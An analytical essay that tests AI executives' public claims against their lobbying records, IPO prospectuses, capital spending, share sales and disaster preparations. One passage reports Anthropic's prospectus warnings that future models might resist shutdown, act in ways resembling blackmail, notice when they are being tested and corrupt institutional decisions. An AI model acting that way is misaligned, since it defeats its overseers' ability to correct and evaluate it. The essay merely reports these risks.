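In May 2023 Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke the licences of companies that broke the rules. The following month TIME reported, citing documents from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied to lighten the EU's AI Act. In 2022 the company had told officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves "high-risk", a label that would have brought strict legal duties. The law included some of the changes OpenAI asked for.

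The two positions don't clearly contradict each other, though critics often cite them as proof of hypocrisy. OpenAI made its argument in Europe months before Altman testified, and before it had released ChatGPT. Altman proposed licences for models above a threshold of capability, while the European dispute was about whether to put strict duties on a model already on sale. Someone could consistently want tough rules for dangerous future models and light ones for GPT-3. But this combination suited OpenAI, because the strict rules would apply mostly to products it wasn't yet selling. The European lobbying is also hard to reconcile with Altman's private promise in 2015 to support all regulation.

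In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing powerful AI. Two months earlier, OpenAI had made a similar case in a submission to the White House, asking for protection from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government and warning that China was catching up. Senators and White House officials were therefore hearing the same message in 2025, but it differed from what Altman had said in 2023.

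Google's record resembles OpenAI's. Pichai wrote in a newspaper article in January 2020 that AI was too important not to regulate. According to TIME, Google and Microsoft both lobbied EU officials to reduce the AI Act's burden on large providers. These positions can be consistent, and companies in most industries publicly support regulation in principle while contesting the details in private. An outsider can't tell from this whether Pichai wanted regulation but disliked the draft, or never wanted any.

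In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047, an AI safety bill, by removing the state's power to act against a company before any harm had occurred. After the legislators amended the bill, Anthropic told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic made its requests in public letters, so they aren't evidence that it says different things in public and in private, though some safety campaigners thought a safety-minded company shouldn't have made them. In 2025 Amodei argued in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation.

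Meta and Nvidia are the most consistent of these companies. Zuckerberg has complained publicly that European rules hold back AI, and in July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Huang has argued against controls on chip exports both on stage and at the White House. Both men's public positions match their interests, so they have no reason to tell officials something different. An executive who tells the public that he wants rules will find it much harder to be consistent, because his lobbyists will eventually have to object to one. Consistency is therefore a poor measure of which executives are more sincere.

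Companies seem to tell officials much the same thing about inevitability as they tell everyone else. Experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies invoke the race with China when they lobby, and executives do the same in public. Companies would have no reason to tell legislators privately that governments could easily stop AI, which would be a striking contradiction of their public claims.

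### What a prospectus can prove

Executives take a bigger legal risk when they mislead investors. If a prospectus contains a false statement about something important, investors who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and published the prospectus on October 26.

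Many claims that AI is inevitable are opinions, which are harder to police than facts. The US Supreme Court considered when opinions can mislead investors in *Omnicare* in 2015. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had written that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug companies, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued. The Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that a stated opinion is false if the speaker doesn't hold it. A company can also mislead investors by omitting facts about the basis for its opinion that a reasonable investor would expect to be told, such as that its own lawyers had advised the opposite.

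The law can punish an executive for lying to investors and for some kinds of concealment, but not for talking himself into a belief. Suppose a chief executive writes in a prospectus, "We believe AGI will arrive by 2030." If he privately expects it in 2045, the statement is false when he signs it, even if AGI arrives in 2029. If he does expect it by 2030 but leaves out that most of his own researchers expect it in 2045, he may still have misled investors. If he has merely talked himself into 2030, he has told the truth about his opinion.

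Lawyers respond to these rules by cutting predictions and adding warnings. Congress gives listed companies some protection for their forecasts, but not when they first sell shares to the public. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, told Hindustan Times that disclosing the dangers limits Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks when they go public.

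A prospectus therefore tends to understate executives' confidence in their predictions and exaggerate their worry about any given risk. Anthropic had a particular reason to mention extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that in September one of the company's researchers resigned with a public warning, and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. After that, Anthropic would have been foolish to omit the risk even if its executives thought the fear was absurd.

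### Does Anthropic play down the danger to investors?

Many news reports presented Anthropic's prospectus as a surprising admission. The Los Angeles Times, covering a leaked draft in *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, wrote that Anthropic had "disclosed" that its technology poses existential risks to humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the published text on his blog thezvi, thinks Anthropic is instead "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In his view, it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats the problem of keeping AI under control as fairly ordinary.

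He is right about the grammar of the most famous passage. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic wrote that concerns about catastrophic or existential risk had been raised "both within our organization" and by outside researchers, regulators and others. The headlines presented these concerns as a warning from the company itself. The difference matters under *Omnicare* because "we believe AI could destroy humanity" would have been false unless Anthropic held that opinion, while "people have raised concerns" is true as long as people have raised them.

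Amodei describes AI's risks quite differently under his own name than Anthropic does in its prospectus. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that he believed humanity was entering a rite of passage, and that it was "deeply unclear" whether its institutions were mature enough to survive the power they were about to receive. In September, he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that its models might improve too fast for its safety measures to keep up, and listed the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention and harm to its reputation and business. The passages that reporters quoted included no date or probability.

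But a risk section is supposed to cover what could cost shareholders money, which partly explains the dull tone. Anthropic's even lists as a commercial risk the possibility that society might come to regard AI systems as enslaved. The warnings themselves are serious. Anthropic told investors that AI could advance beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control", as Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports. It said that future models might resist shutdown or behave in ways "resembling blackmail". In the draft, it warned that misaligned systems, meaning ones that pursue goals people didn't intend, could "corrupt institutional decision-making", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. It also conceded that models may notice when someone is testing them, which it called a "significant limitation" on its ability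 to judge whether they are safe.

The founders' letter to shareholders supports Mowshowitz better than the risk section does, because founders have much more freedom over the letter's tone, even though lawyers check it too. Boston 25 News quotes them as writing that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had founded Anthropic largely to help the world get the benefits and avoid the dangers. The first statement is general enough to apply to electricity. Amodei sounds far more alarmed in his essays.

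Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down how much it would give up for safety. The evidence is mixed. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes the company's warning to investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained competitors. But Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the draft called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and gave no figure for what the company spends on it. Earlier in September Anthropic had told the public that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July, but the draft did not include that figure.

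Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic sounds calmer to investors than Amodei does to the public, though it doesn't hide the dangers. This is only weak evidence about what Amodei believes. His lawyers would have toned down his claims for the prospectus even if he meant every word of his essays, and the prospectus might look the same if he had exaggerated in them.

### Racing for investors, slowing down for the public

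Anthropic's plans are harder to reconcile with Amodei's essays than its warnings are. Mowshowitz writes that the business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic says it will lose to rivals without it. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that in the draft the company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models necessary to stay competitive. Yet in September Amodei had proposed an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement and called on the industry to slow down.

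A person can hold both positions, because a company may need to race as long as its competitors do even if its chief executive sincerely wishes that someone would make them all stop. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus this way too, since Anthropic commits itself to outside evaluators but says that the rest of Amodei's plan has to cover the whole industry. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic amended the filing to add that it doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. Investors who read the whole filing would learn that the company wants to automate its research and that it sees a limit to how far it can safely go.

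In June, three days after submitting its draft, Anthropic published an essay arguing that the world should keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, compares the two documents and argues against calling this hypocrisy. A company can want the option to pause without predicting that a pause will be needed. But it shouldn't also tell people that the option could never be used, and in January Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown untenable.

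An older pitch to investors is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic says in public. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that the pitch said companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei told the public that if one company held back, others would get there nearly as fast. The pitch makes Anthropic look like a good investment because a lead would last, whereas the essay makes restraint look pointless because a lead would hardly matter. Both claims could be true if the companies behind could catch a leader that paused but never one that kept going. But they would have to be very close behind, and then it's hard to see why they could never catch up.

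### The thinner record on SpaceX

Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026. Risk factors took up about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of its prospectus, or 14%. In Anthropic's prospectus, they took up 80 of 261 pages in the draft, or 31%, and 93 of 335 in the published version, or 28%. SpaceX's 38 pages also had to cover its rocket launches and satellite network.

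Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other executive, and three months after the share sale he echoed Amodei's call for a slowdown. The short risk section is only weak evidence that he was less eager to frighten investors than the public. Lawyers differ in how much they pad, and one paragraph saying that xAI's models could end civilisation would be a stronger warning than ninety pages about lawsuits. The comparison is better evidence of how unusual Anthropic's filing is than of whether Musk believes what he says.

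In June, OpenAI also filed confidentially to go public, but Yeni Şafak reports that the company plans to delay its listing until 2027. There is therefore no public prospectus to compare with Altman's announcement of the singularity.

### Contradiction, emphasis and a change of mind

Two statements contradict each other only if they use words in the same sense, refer to the same time, and can't both be true. Very few of the pairs of statements from AI companies contradict each other in this way. ExxonMobil's statements did in the years when its scientists treated human-caused warming as established and its advertorials treated it as an open question. Anthropic's claims about whether the leader in AI can stay ahead come fairly close, but they were made nearly three years apart. In that time Amodei had seen DeepSeek and others catch up quickly. Anthropic now warns investors that the differences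 between advanced models may narrow, so it no longer seems to be telling investors and the public opposite things.

A change of emphasis is more common. In the Big Technology profile, Amodei acknowledged that as powerful AI came closer he had wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly". The prospectus changes the emphasis in the other direction. A doctor who sounds calmer with a patient than with a colleague isn't necessarily deceiving anyone, but he is if he leaves out something the patient needs to know. ExxonMobil misled readers in that way by saying nothing about unsellable oil, and OpenAI's founders did so on a smaller scale by not saying how long they meant to stay open.

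Someone who has honestly changed his mind gives his new opinion to every audience at about the same time, and can say what changed it. Altman's retreat from licensing partly fits this description, since senators and the White House heard the same thing in 2025. He also had a plausible reason, because DeepSeek had just shown how close China was. But a government hostile to AI regulation had also taken office, and the new position suited OpenAI, which by then had far more to lose from a licensing agency than in 2023. His change of mind would have been much more convincing if it had cost him money.

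## What their investments show about their beliefs

Executives risk little by calling AI inevitable, so defenders of their sincerity point to the large sums their companies spend on data centres. Jack Clark did this when he said the companies were putting money down on their prediction. The defenders argue that executives who privately thought AGI was a fantasy wouldn't commit hundreds of billions of dollars to it, because doing so would wreck their own companies.

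*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital spending, or spending on long-lived things such as buildings and servers, at four big technology companies. In October the companies expected to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, much of it on AI. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

| Company | January forecast of 2026 capital spending | October forecast |
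|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

OpenAI's plans are harder to determine. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes OpenAI's Stargate project as a $500 billion plan whose costs the company expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. In November 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect it to spend about $600 billion on computing power by 2030. The last two figures cover different periods, and without a public prospectus, outsiders can't tell how much of either amount OpenAI is obliged to pay.

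Anthropic's obligations are clearer. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company's final prospectus lists roughly $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30. One contract obliges Anthropic to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036. Under another, it could pay SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Musk's SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion by 2029. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion.

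### Why a doubter might spend as much as a believer

An executive can approve this kind of spending without being sure that AI will succeed. Suppose a project costs 1 and returns 10 if demand for AI arrives, and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance of demand is p, the expected profit is 10p − 1, so the project is worth funding whenever p is above 10%. A believer who puts the chance at 90% expects a profit of 8, and a gambler who puts it at 15% expects a profit of 0.5. Both would fund the project, so an outsider can't tell from the decision which of them made it.

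The threshold is lower still if the person deciding takes a larger share of the gains than of the losses. Suppose he takes 20% of the gains but bears only 5% of the losses. Success earns him 0.2 × 9, or 1.8, and failure costs him 0.05. He breaks even when 1.8p = 0.05(1 − p), at a probability of about 3%. If he thinks the chance of success is 5%, he expects the company to lose 0.5 on average but still expects to gain slightly himself. Many chief executives are in roughly this position, since their pay rises with the share price in a boom and they rarely have to give it back after a crash.

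The size of the investment could reveal more than the decision to invest. A company's first AI data centre may return ten times its cost if demand arrives, but its twentieth will serve less eager customers and return less. If the twentieth would return only 1.25 times its cost, it is worth building only if the chance of demand is above 80%. Outsiders could roughly estimate a company's confidence from what it expected to earn from its latest data centre, but companies don't publish those figures.

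A company can invest heavily in AI because it expects demand, without believing that AI is inevitable. Someone who lays railway track expects passengers, but may still think the railways could have been stopped. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, defended his company's spending in October as a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and predicted that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence by Amazon or Google to investors that quarter. They may have thought investors would rather hear about customers. Still, the two companies plan to spend more than $400 billion in a year, and they justify it without any claim about AGI.

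CNA reports that Anthropic's September draft prospectus also called its commitments necessary because customers would want more computing power than anyone could supply. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use rather than serving customers. That spending is better evidence that its leaders expect AI to keep improving, because a company that thought progress was about to stall would have less reason to develop new models. It might still develop them to avoid losing customers to a rival with a slightly better model.

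The contracts are also weak evidence about the "unstoppable" claim. A company that thought governments would probably close its data centres within five years wouldn't promise to pay for computing power until 2036. Anthropic's leaders presumably don't expect such closures, but they may still think governments could order them. They also know that if governments restricted only the training of new models, Anthropic could still use its computing power to run existing ones.

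### Executives who would rather overspend

Two of the biggest spenders have openly said they might be building too much. In July 2024 Pichai told investors that for Google the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. He said that if the company overinvested, it could find other uses for the infrastructure.

Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but he saw more risk in building too slowly and being unprepared if superintelligence came early. The next month he told investors that if superintelligence came late, Meta could use the extra computing power in its existing business. At worst, he said, Meta would build more slowly for a while until it needed the capacity it already had.

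Both men were describing a bet they would make without being certain. They may still believe that powerful AI is coming. Zuckerberg may be almost sure of it and unsure only about the date, which would be a reason to invest early. But his spending doesn't prove he is certain, because he has explained why he would spend the money even if he weren't.

There is better evidence that Pichai isn't spending just to impress the stock market. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell about 11% one evening in October after the company reported that heavy spending on AI had reduced its profit and left it with negative cash flow. Alphabet still plans to increase its spending significantly in 2027. Pichai probably expects the demand, but he hardly needs to believe in AGI to expect it, since revenue at Google's cloud business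 had doubled in a year.

### Who pays if the demand doesn't arrive

A company that signs a large contract may be able to get out of it. Either Anthropic or SpaceXAI can cancel their contract on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in January and March 2027. The full rate is about $3.1 billion a month from December, so if Anthropic left as soon as it could, it would owe at most about $22 billion from December on, less than a fifth of the headline figure. Musk can also take his chips back, which may explain why he is willing to rent them to a competitor. The Amazon contract is much stricter, because Anthropic must pay the minimum whether or not it uses the computing power, and can leave only if Amazon seriously breaches the agreement and fails to fix the breach.

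But Anthropic can't lose more money than it has. It had about $131 billion on hand in June, according to thezvi, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sale. Together these would cover less than 30% of its commitments. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors, and if they don't provide it, the suppliers will bear much of the loss.

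Some of those suppliers are also investors. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and the chip designer Broadcom, bought $26 billion of Anthropic's stock alongside the public offering. Broadcom leases computing equipment to Anthropic, has offered to help finance the rent and now owns about $1 billion of its shares. Such an investment is less risky for a supplier than it seems. Suppose a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a customer that would otherwise have bought none of its chips, and the customer spends all the money on chips that cost $400 million to make. If the customer then fails, the chipmaker has lost $400 million.

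Large promises can also be less binding than they sound. In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. By February, Fortune was reporting that Huang had said this was "never a commitment".

Meta has shared its risk with outside investors. Fitzgerald notes that the company is putting up only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will then lease. Meta can leave the Louisiana site after four years, though it has promised to compensate the investors if the buildings are worth less than an agreed amount when it leaves.

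Borrowing shifts much less risk to lenders when the borrower is rich. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet will have to repay its bonds even if every AI data centre stands empty. But it also raised $12.4 billion in the third quarter by selling new shares, and the buyers will share any losses.

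### What executives do with their own money

Executives' personal investments should be better evidence of their beliefs, because the executives bear any losses themselves. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005), the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate developed a way to infer CEOs' beliefs from such investments, using data on 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994.

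Chief executives' salaries, reputations and shares all depend on one company, so they have good reason to put some of their wealth elsewhere. Many also hold stock options, which let them buy shares at a price set when they received the options. Once the share price has risen well above that, a cautious executive will usually buy the shares and sell them. Malmendier and Tate looked for chief executives who didn't. In one test, they identified those who had at least twice kept options with five years left to run after the shares had risen more than 67% above the set price. In another, they identified those who had kept valuable options until the final year of the options' ten-year term.

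They concluded that these executives expected their companies to do better than the market did. On average the executives were too optimistic, since they gained nothing by waiting compared with an investor in the S&P 500 index. Their companies also invested more when they had plenty of cash. This fits the theory, because a chief executive who thinks the market undervalues his company won't want to sell new shares to pay for a project. By that reasoning, Alphabet's sale of $12.4 billion in new shares is a small sign that Pichai doesn't think the market badly undervalues his company.

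Malmendier and Tate measured how executives' opinions of their own companies differed from the market's, not whether they believed in a technology. Suppose an AI company's share price reflects a 70% chance of AGI by 2035. An executive who puts the chance at 60% has a reason to sell, even though he thinks AGI will probably arrive. An executive who is certain of AGI but expects competition to wipe out the profits also has a reason to sell. The head of a chip company might doubt that AGI will ever arrive but still keep every share because he expects to sell a lot of chips.

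| Seller | Date | Amount | Approximate share of holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | November 2021 | $285 million | Half |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | June–October 2025 | Over $1 billion | Less than 1% |
| Mark Stevens, Nvidia director | August–September 2026 | $947 million | 13% |
| Each of Anthropic's seven founders | November 2026 | $280 million | 1.4% |

Huang sold his shares under a plan he had adopted that March, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Completes $1 Billion Share Sale* (2025). American executives often use such plans, which fix the terms of their sales in advance, to avoid suspicion of insider trading. The timing of his sales is therefore no evidence of what he thought that summer. When he and other Nvidia executives were selling in 2024, the corporate governance expert Nell Minow told Fortune (2024) that they seemed to be "getting a little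 nervous" because the shares had risen so far. Perhaps they were, but Huang kept nearly all his shares. The holdings from a September 2026 filing listed in Business Standard's *Huang, wife transfer 59 mn Nvidia shares worth $10.7 bn* total about 811 million shares, including those in family trusts and companies.

The transfer in that headline was tax planning. In 2016 Huang and his wife put Nvidia shares worth about $51 million into two trusts that would pay them an annuity for ten years and then pass whatever was left to their heirs, with little or no gift tax. By March 2026 those shares were worth $10.7 billion. This doesn't prove that Huang foresaw the AI boom, because the trusts were worth setting up even if he thought a boom was unlikely. If the shares had done badly, the couple would have got them back through the annuity and lost little more than the legal fees.

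Stevens's sales are somewhat more informative because he didn't use a plan fixed in advance. But Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Edges Down Overnight After 6-Day Winning Streak* reports that he had been selling routinely throughout 2026, and he kept more than 26 million shares. Online commenters suspected he knew Nvidia was about to run into trouble, though IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Board Member Cashed Out Nearly $1B Just Before Huang Scandal* says nobody has established that he traded illegally.

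That trouble had little to do with demand for AI. Nvidia's shares traded at around $205 in late October, when reports about Huang's private life first appeared, and fell to about $151 after he resigned on November 12. Nvidia reinstated him eleven days later (Khaleej Times, *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, President 'effective immediately'*, 2026). Someone with his whole fortune in Nvidia would have lost about a quarter of it in a few weeks, even if he had been right about AI. A sensible person with that much in one company will sell some of it whatever he believes about AGI.

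Nadella sold about half of his Microsoft shares a year before ChatGPT appeared, which looks more like a loss of faith. Microsoft said that he was diversifying. Selling that November also saved him millions of dollars, because he lived in Washington state, which was about to introduce a 7% tax on large capital gains.

### Founders who can't sell, or have nothing to sell

Anthropic's founders sold some of their shares in the company's public offering. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) points out that they got $83 a share, a price the company had fixed hours before the public could trade, and that anyone who bought at the first market price of $111.50 had lost 27% within a week. This may be unfair to the buyers, but it isn't a sign that the founders doubted AI. Each sold 3,378,378 shares, which is less than 1.5% of their holdings. IBTimes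 UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* puts those holdings at 230 million to 246 million shares each.

The odd number of shares would have been worth $250 million at $74 each, the middle of the price range the company first advertised. The founders therefore probably decided how much cash they wanted and calculated the number of shares from that. Almost anybody in their position would want to sell the first 1% or so, because the cash would make them rich for life even if the company failed.

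Keeping the other 98.6% isn't strong evidence of faith either. The founders have little choice for now, because they have agreed not to sell for up to 365 days, though *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that they may be able to sell some shares after about 180. It also reports that the prospectus describes their pledges to give away 80% of their wealth as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offering price. If the founders mean to keep the pledge, charities will bear most of any fall in the share price, so the founders would be risking less of their own money by holding on than it appears.

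Once those restrictions end, the decisions of Anthropic's founders to sell or hold their shares will be more informative than those of most founders. Zuckerberg has to keep a large block of special shares to control Meta, so he might hold them even if he thought the price was too high. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through one special share that has no claim on profits, so they can sell their ordinary shares without losing that control. If they sold most of those shares in late 2027 and didn't give the money away, that would suggest they thought the market was too optimistic about Anthropic.

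Altman told senators in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. That removes one obvious reason for him to exaggerate, but it also means he has no OpenAI shares to sell if he changes his mind. He does have other investments that would benefit from an AI boom. In 2021, for example, he put $375 million into the fusion company Helion, which would benefit because data centres need a lot of electricity. OpenAI's employees do have shares, and in October 2025 they sold $6.6 billion worth when the company would have let them sell more than $10 billion. That is better evidence of the price they expected than of whether they thought anyone could stop AI, though some people took it as a sign of confidence.

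There is less evidence about the others. Zuckerberg and his wife promised in 2015 to give away 99% of their Meta shares during their lives, and he has regularly sold shares to fund their philanthropy. He made that promise years before the current boom, so neither it nor the resulting sales are evidence of what he thinks about superintelligence. Musk's stake in SpaceX gives him control of rockets and satellites as well as xAI. Hassabis runs a division of Alphabet and, unlike Pichai, doesn't have to publish his trades.

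### Investors and other people's money

Venture capitalists' pay closely resembles the lopsided bet above. The partners in a venture fund typically keep 20% of its profits but put up only 1% or 2% of its money, while pension funds, universities and other clients supply the rest. With a 2% share of the losses, the break-even probability in the earlier example falls to about 1%. The partners also charge an annual fee, often around 2% of the fund, whether or not its investments succeed. Their incentives aren't quite this lopsided, because a failed investment usually reduces the profits they share from the successful ones, and a partner with a bad record will struggle to raise another fund. Still, a venture capitalist who puts clients' money into AI needn't think that AGI is likely, let alone inevitable.

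Investors' sales can be misleading too, because an investor who still believes in AI may sell one AI stock to invest in another company. SoftBank sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion in October 2025, but its founder, Masayoshi Son, said he hadn't wanted to sell a single share and needed the money to invest in OpenAI. He gave up shares in a profitable AI company for a riskier bet on AGI, which is better evidence of belief than keeping them would have been. Son also had much more of his own wealth at stake than a typical fund partner because he was SoftBank's largest shareholder.

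Investments are least useful for judging whether executives believe their warnings. Mowshowitz notes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's stock and its bonds will perform identically. A founder who thinks there is a 25% chance of extinction gains nothing by moving his money somewhere safer, since he wouldn't be alive to spend it if extinction happened. He could therefore keep all his shares and still believe his warning.

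## What personal preparations for disaster show

A founder who fears that AI will kill everyone gains nothing by selling his shares, but he might still buy land, supplies or a shelter. Several technology executives have bought these, and their critics often conclude that they privately expect AI to cause a disaster. Whether the purchases support that conclusion depends on what the executives were preparing for and how much the preparations cost them.

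### What is known, and from whom

In 2016, when Altman was running Y Combinator and helping to lead OpenAI, he told the New Yorker that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and a "big patch of land in Big Sur", on the California coast. The profile adds that his backup plan was to fly with the investor Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand (quoted in SFist, 2016). Soon afterwards Altman told Business Insider by email that these preparations appealed to "little boy survival fantasies", and that he made them for fun and never expected to use them.

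Altman has since avoided the word "bunker". At a conference in 2023, he said he had "structures", according to Business Insider. In July 2025, on episode *#599* of the podcast This Past Weekend, he told the comedian Theo Von that he had heavy, reinforced concrete basements. When Von called this a bunker, Altman disagreed, but said he had been thinking that he should build a good one. These details all come from Altman himself.

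The evidence about Zuckerberg is firmer. In December 2023 Wired reported, partly from planning documents, that he was building a 1,400-acre compound on the Hawaiian island of Kauai for about $270 million. Its underground shelter covers more than 5,000 square feet, according to Fortune (2024). Zuckerberg has confirmed the space exists but told Bloomberg it was "just like a little shelter". The BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping* reports that it will have its own energy and food supplies, and that workers had to sign non-disclosure agreements. He has also bought 11 properties in Palo Alto. His permits there refer to basements, which some neighbours call a bunker.

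Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early funder of OpenAI, gave the most quoted figure. He guessed, without having surveyed anyone, that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some "apocalypse insurance", as Business Insider's *Silicon Valley billionaires are preparing for the apocalypse* reports from a 2017 New Yorker article by Evan Osnos. He also said that saying you were buying a house in New Zealand was a "wink, wink" way of describing such insurance, so his figure may include people who own a second home there for other reasons.

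In the summer of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." The quote is second-hand, from Karen Hao's 2025 book on OpenAI, which draws on people who were present. Neither Sutskever nor OpenAI answered when Fortune (2025) asked about it. The BBC notes that it is unclear whom he meant by "we", and mentioning a plan in a meeting is far from carrying it out.

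There is little evidence about other executives. RTÉ's *Bunker Mentality*, an overview from May 2025, had no specific details of any bunker belonging to Musk. None of these accounts describes preparations by Amodei, Hassabis, Nadella or Huang, but that may only be because nobody asked them.

### Which disaster?

Most of the people who explained their preparations were worried about something other than AI. The table includes Steve Huffman, chief executive of the discussion site Reddit, whom Osnos interviewed.

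| Preparation | Reason given | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's supplies and land, 2016 | A synthetic virus, an attack by AI, or nuclear war | Altman |
| Altman's trip to New Zealand, 2016 | A pandemic | Altman |
| The bunker Altman was thinking of building, 2025 | Bombs, "not because of AI" | Altman |
| Zuckerberg's Hawaii shelter | Storage and hurricanes | Zuckerberg |
| Huffman's guns, food and motorcycles, 2017 | A temporary collapse of government | Huffman |
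| Sutskever's proposed bunker, 2023 | Governments that would covet AGI | People at the meeting |

AI was only one of three scenarios that Altman said his friends talked about when drunk, and his supplies suit the other two better. He also kept potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from nuclear fallout but would not help against a hostile AI. Some later accounts give AI more prominence than he did. Fortune (2023) describes "AI uprisings that throw nations into fights over scarce resources", which merges two scenarios that the New Yorker listed separately.

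Zuckerberg's explanation for his bunker in Hawaii is plausible. HuffPost's *Mark Zuckerberg Downplays 'Doomsday Bunker' In Hawaii As A 'Little Shelter'* quotes him as calling it a "hurricane shelter or whatever", and a severe hurricane hit Kauai in 1992. He reportedly began work on the ranch as early as 2014, two years before he called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. He may have wanted protection from more than the weather, but fear of an AI takeover is one of the less likely reasons.

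The men Osnos interviewed gave similar reasons. On Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*, he listed pandemics, earthquakes, civil unrest and a loss of trust in American institutions. AI came up mainly because it might put people out of work and turn them against those who built it. Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal who dislikes the survivalist trend, called this a fear of "the pitchforks".

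Someone who fears that AI will provoke a revolt against the rich expects it to change the economy a great deal. But a public angry enough to drive billionaires into hiding might also make governments restrict AI, so this fear is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can stop AI.

Sutskever's remark is the only case in the table that depends on AGI. It suggests that he expected OpenAI to build AGI, so it is decent evidence that he believed the arrival claim. But he wanted to protect OpenAI's scientists from people who would want the technology, and he spoke of releasing AGI as something OpenAI would decide to do once it was ready.

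### What a shelter costs a billionaire

A costly signal has to involve a real sacrifice, and these preparations barely do. Zuckerberg was worth roughly $200 billion when he answered Bloomberg's question. The whole Kauai compound, including the mansions, would cost about 0.14% of that, as if someone with $200,000 spent $270. Altman owned two McLarens in 2016, and his gas masks and antibiotics almost certainly cost less than either car. His land in Big Sur must have cost far more, but he told Business Insider that it was his favourite place in the world, so he may have wanted it anyway.

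At these prices, even someone who thinks a disaster is very unlikely may want a shelter. Suppose a man would give up half his fortune to survive a catastrophe, and a shelter costs 0.1% of his fortune. The shelter is worth buying if there is more than a 0.2% chance that a catastrophe happens and the shelter saves him. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, similarly told Osnos that tech preppers consider a collapse unlikely but very severe, so it is logical for them to spend a fraction of their wealth on protection.

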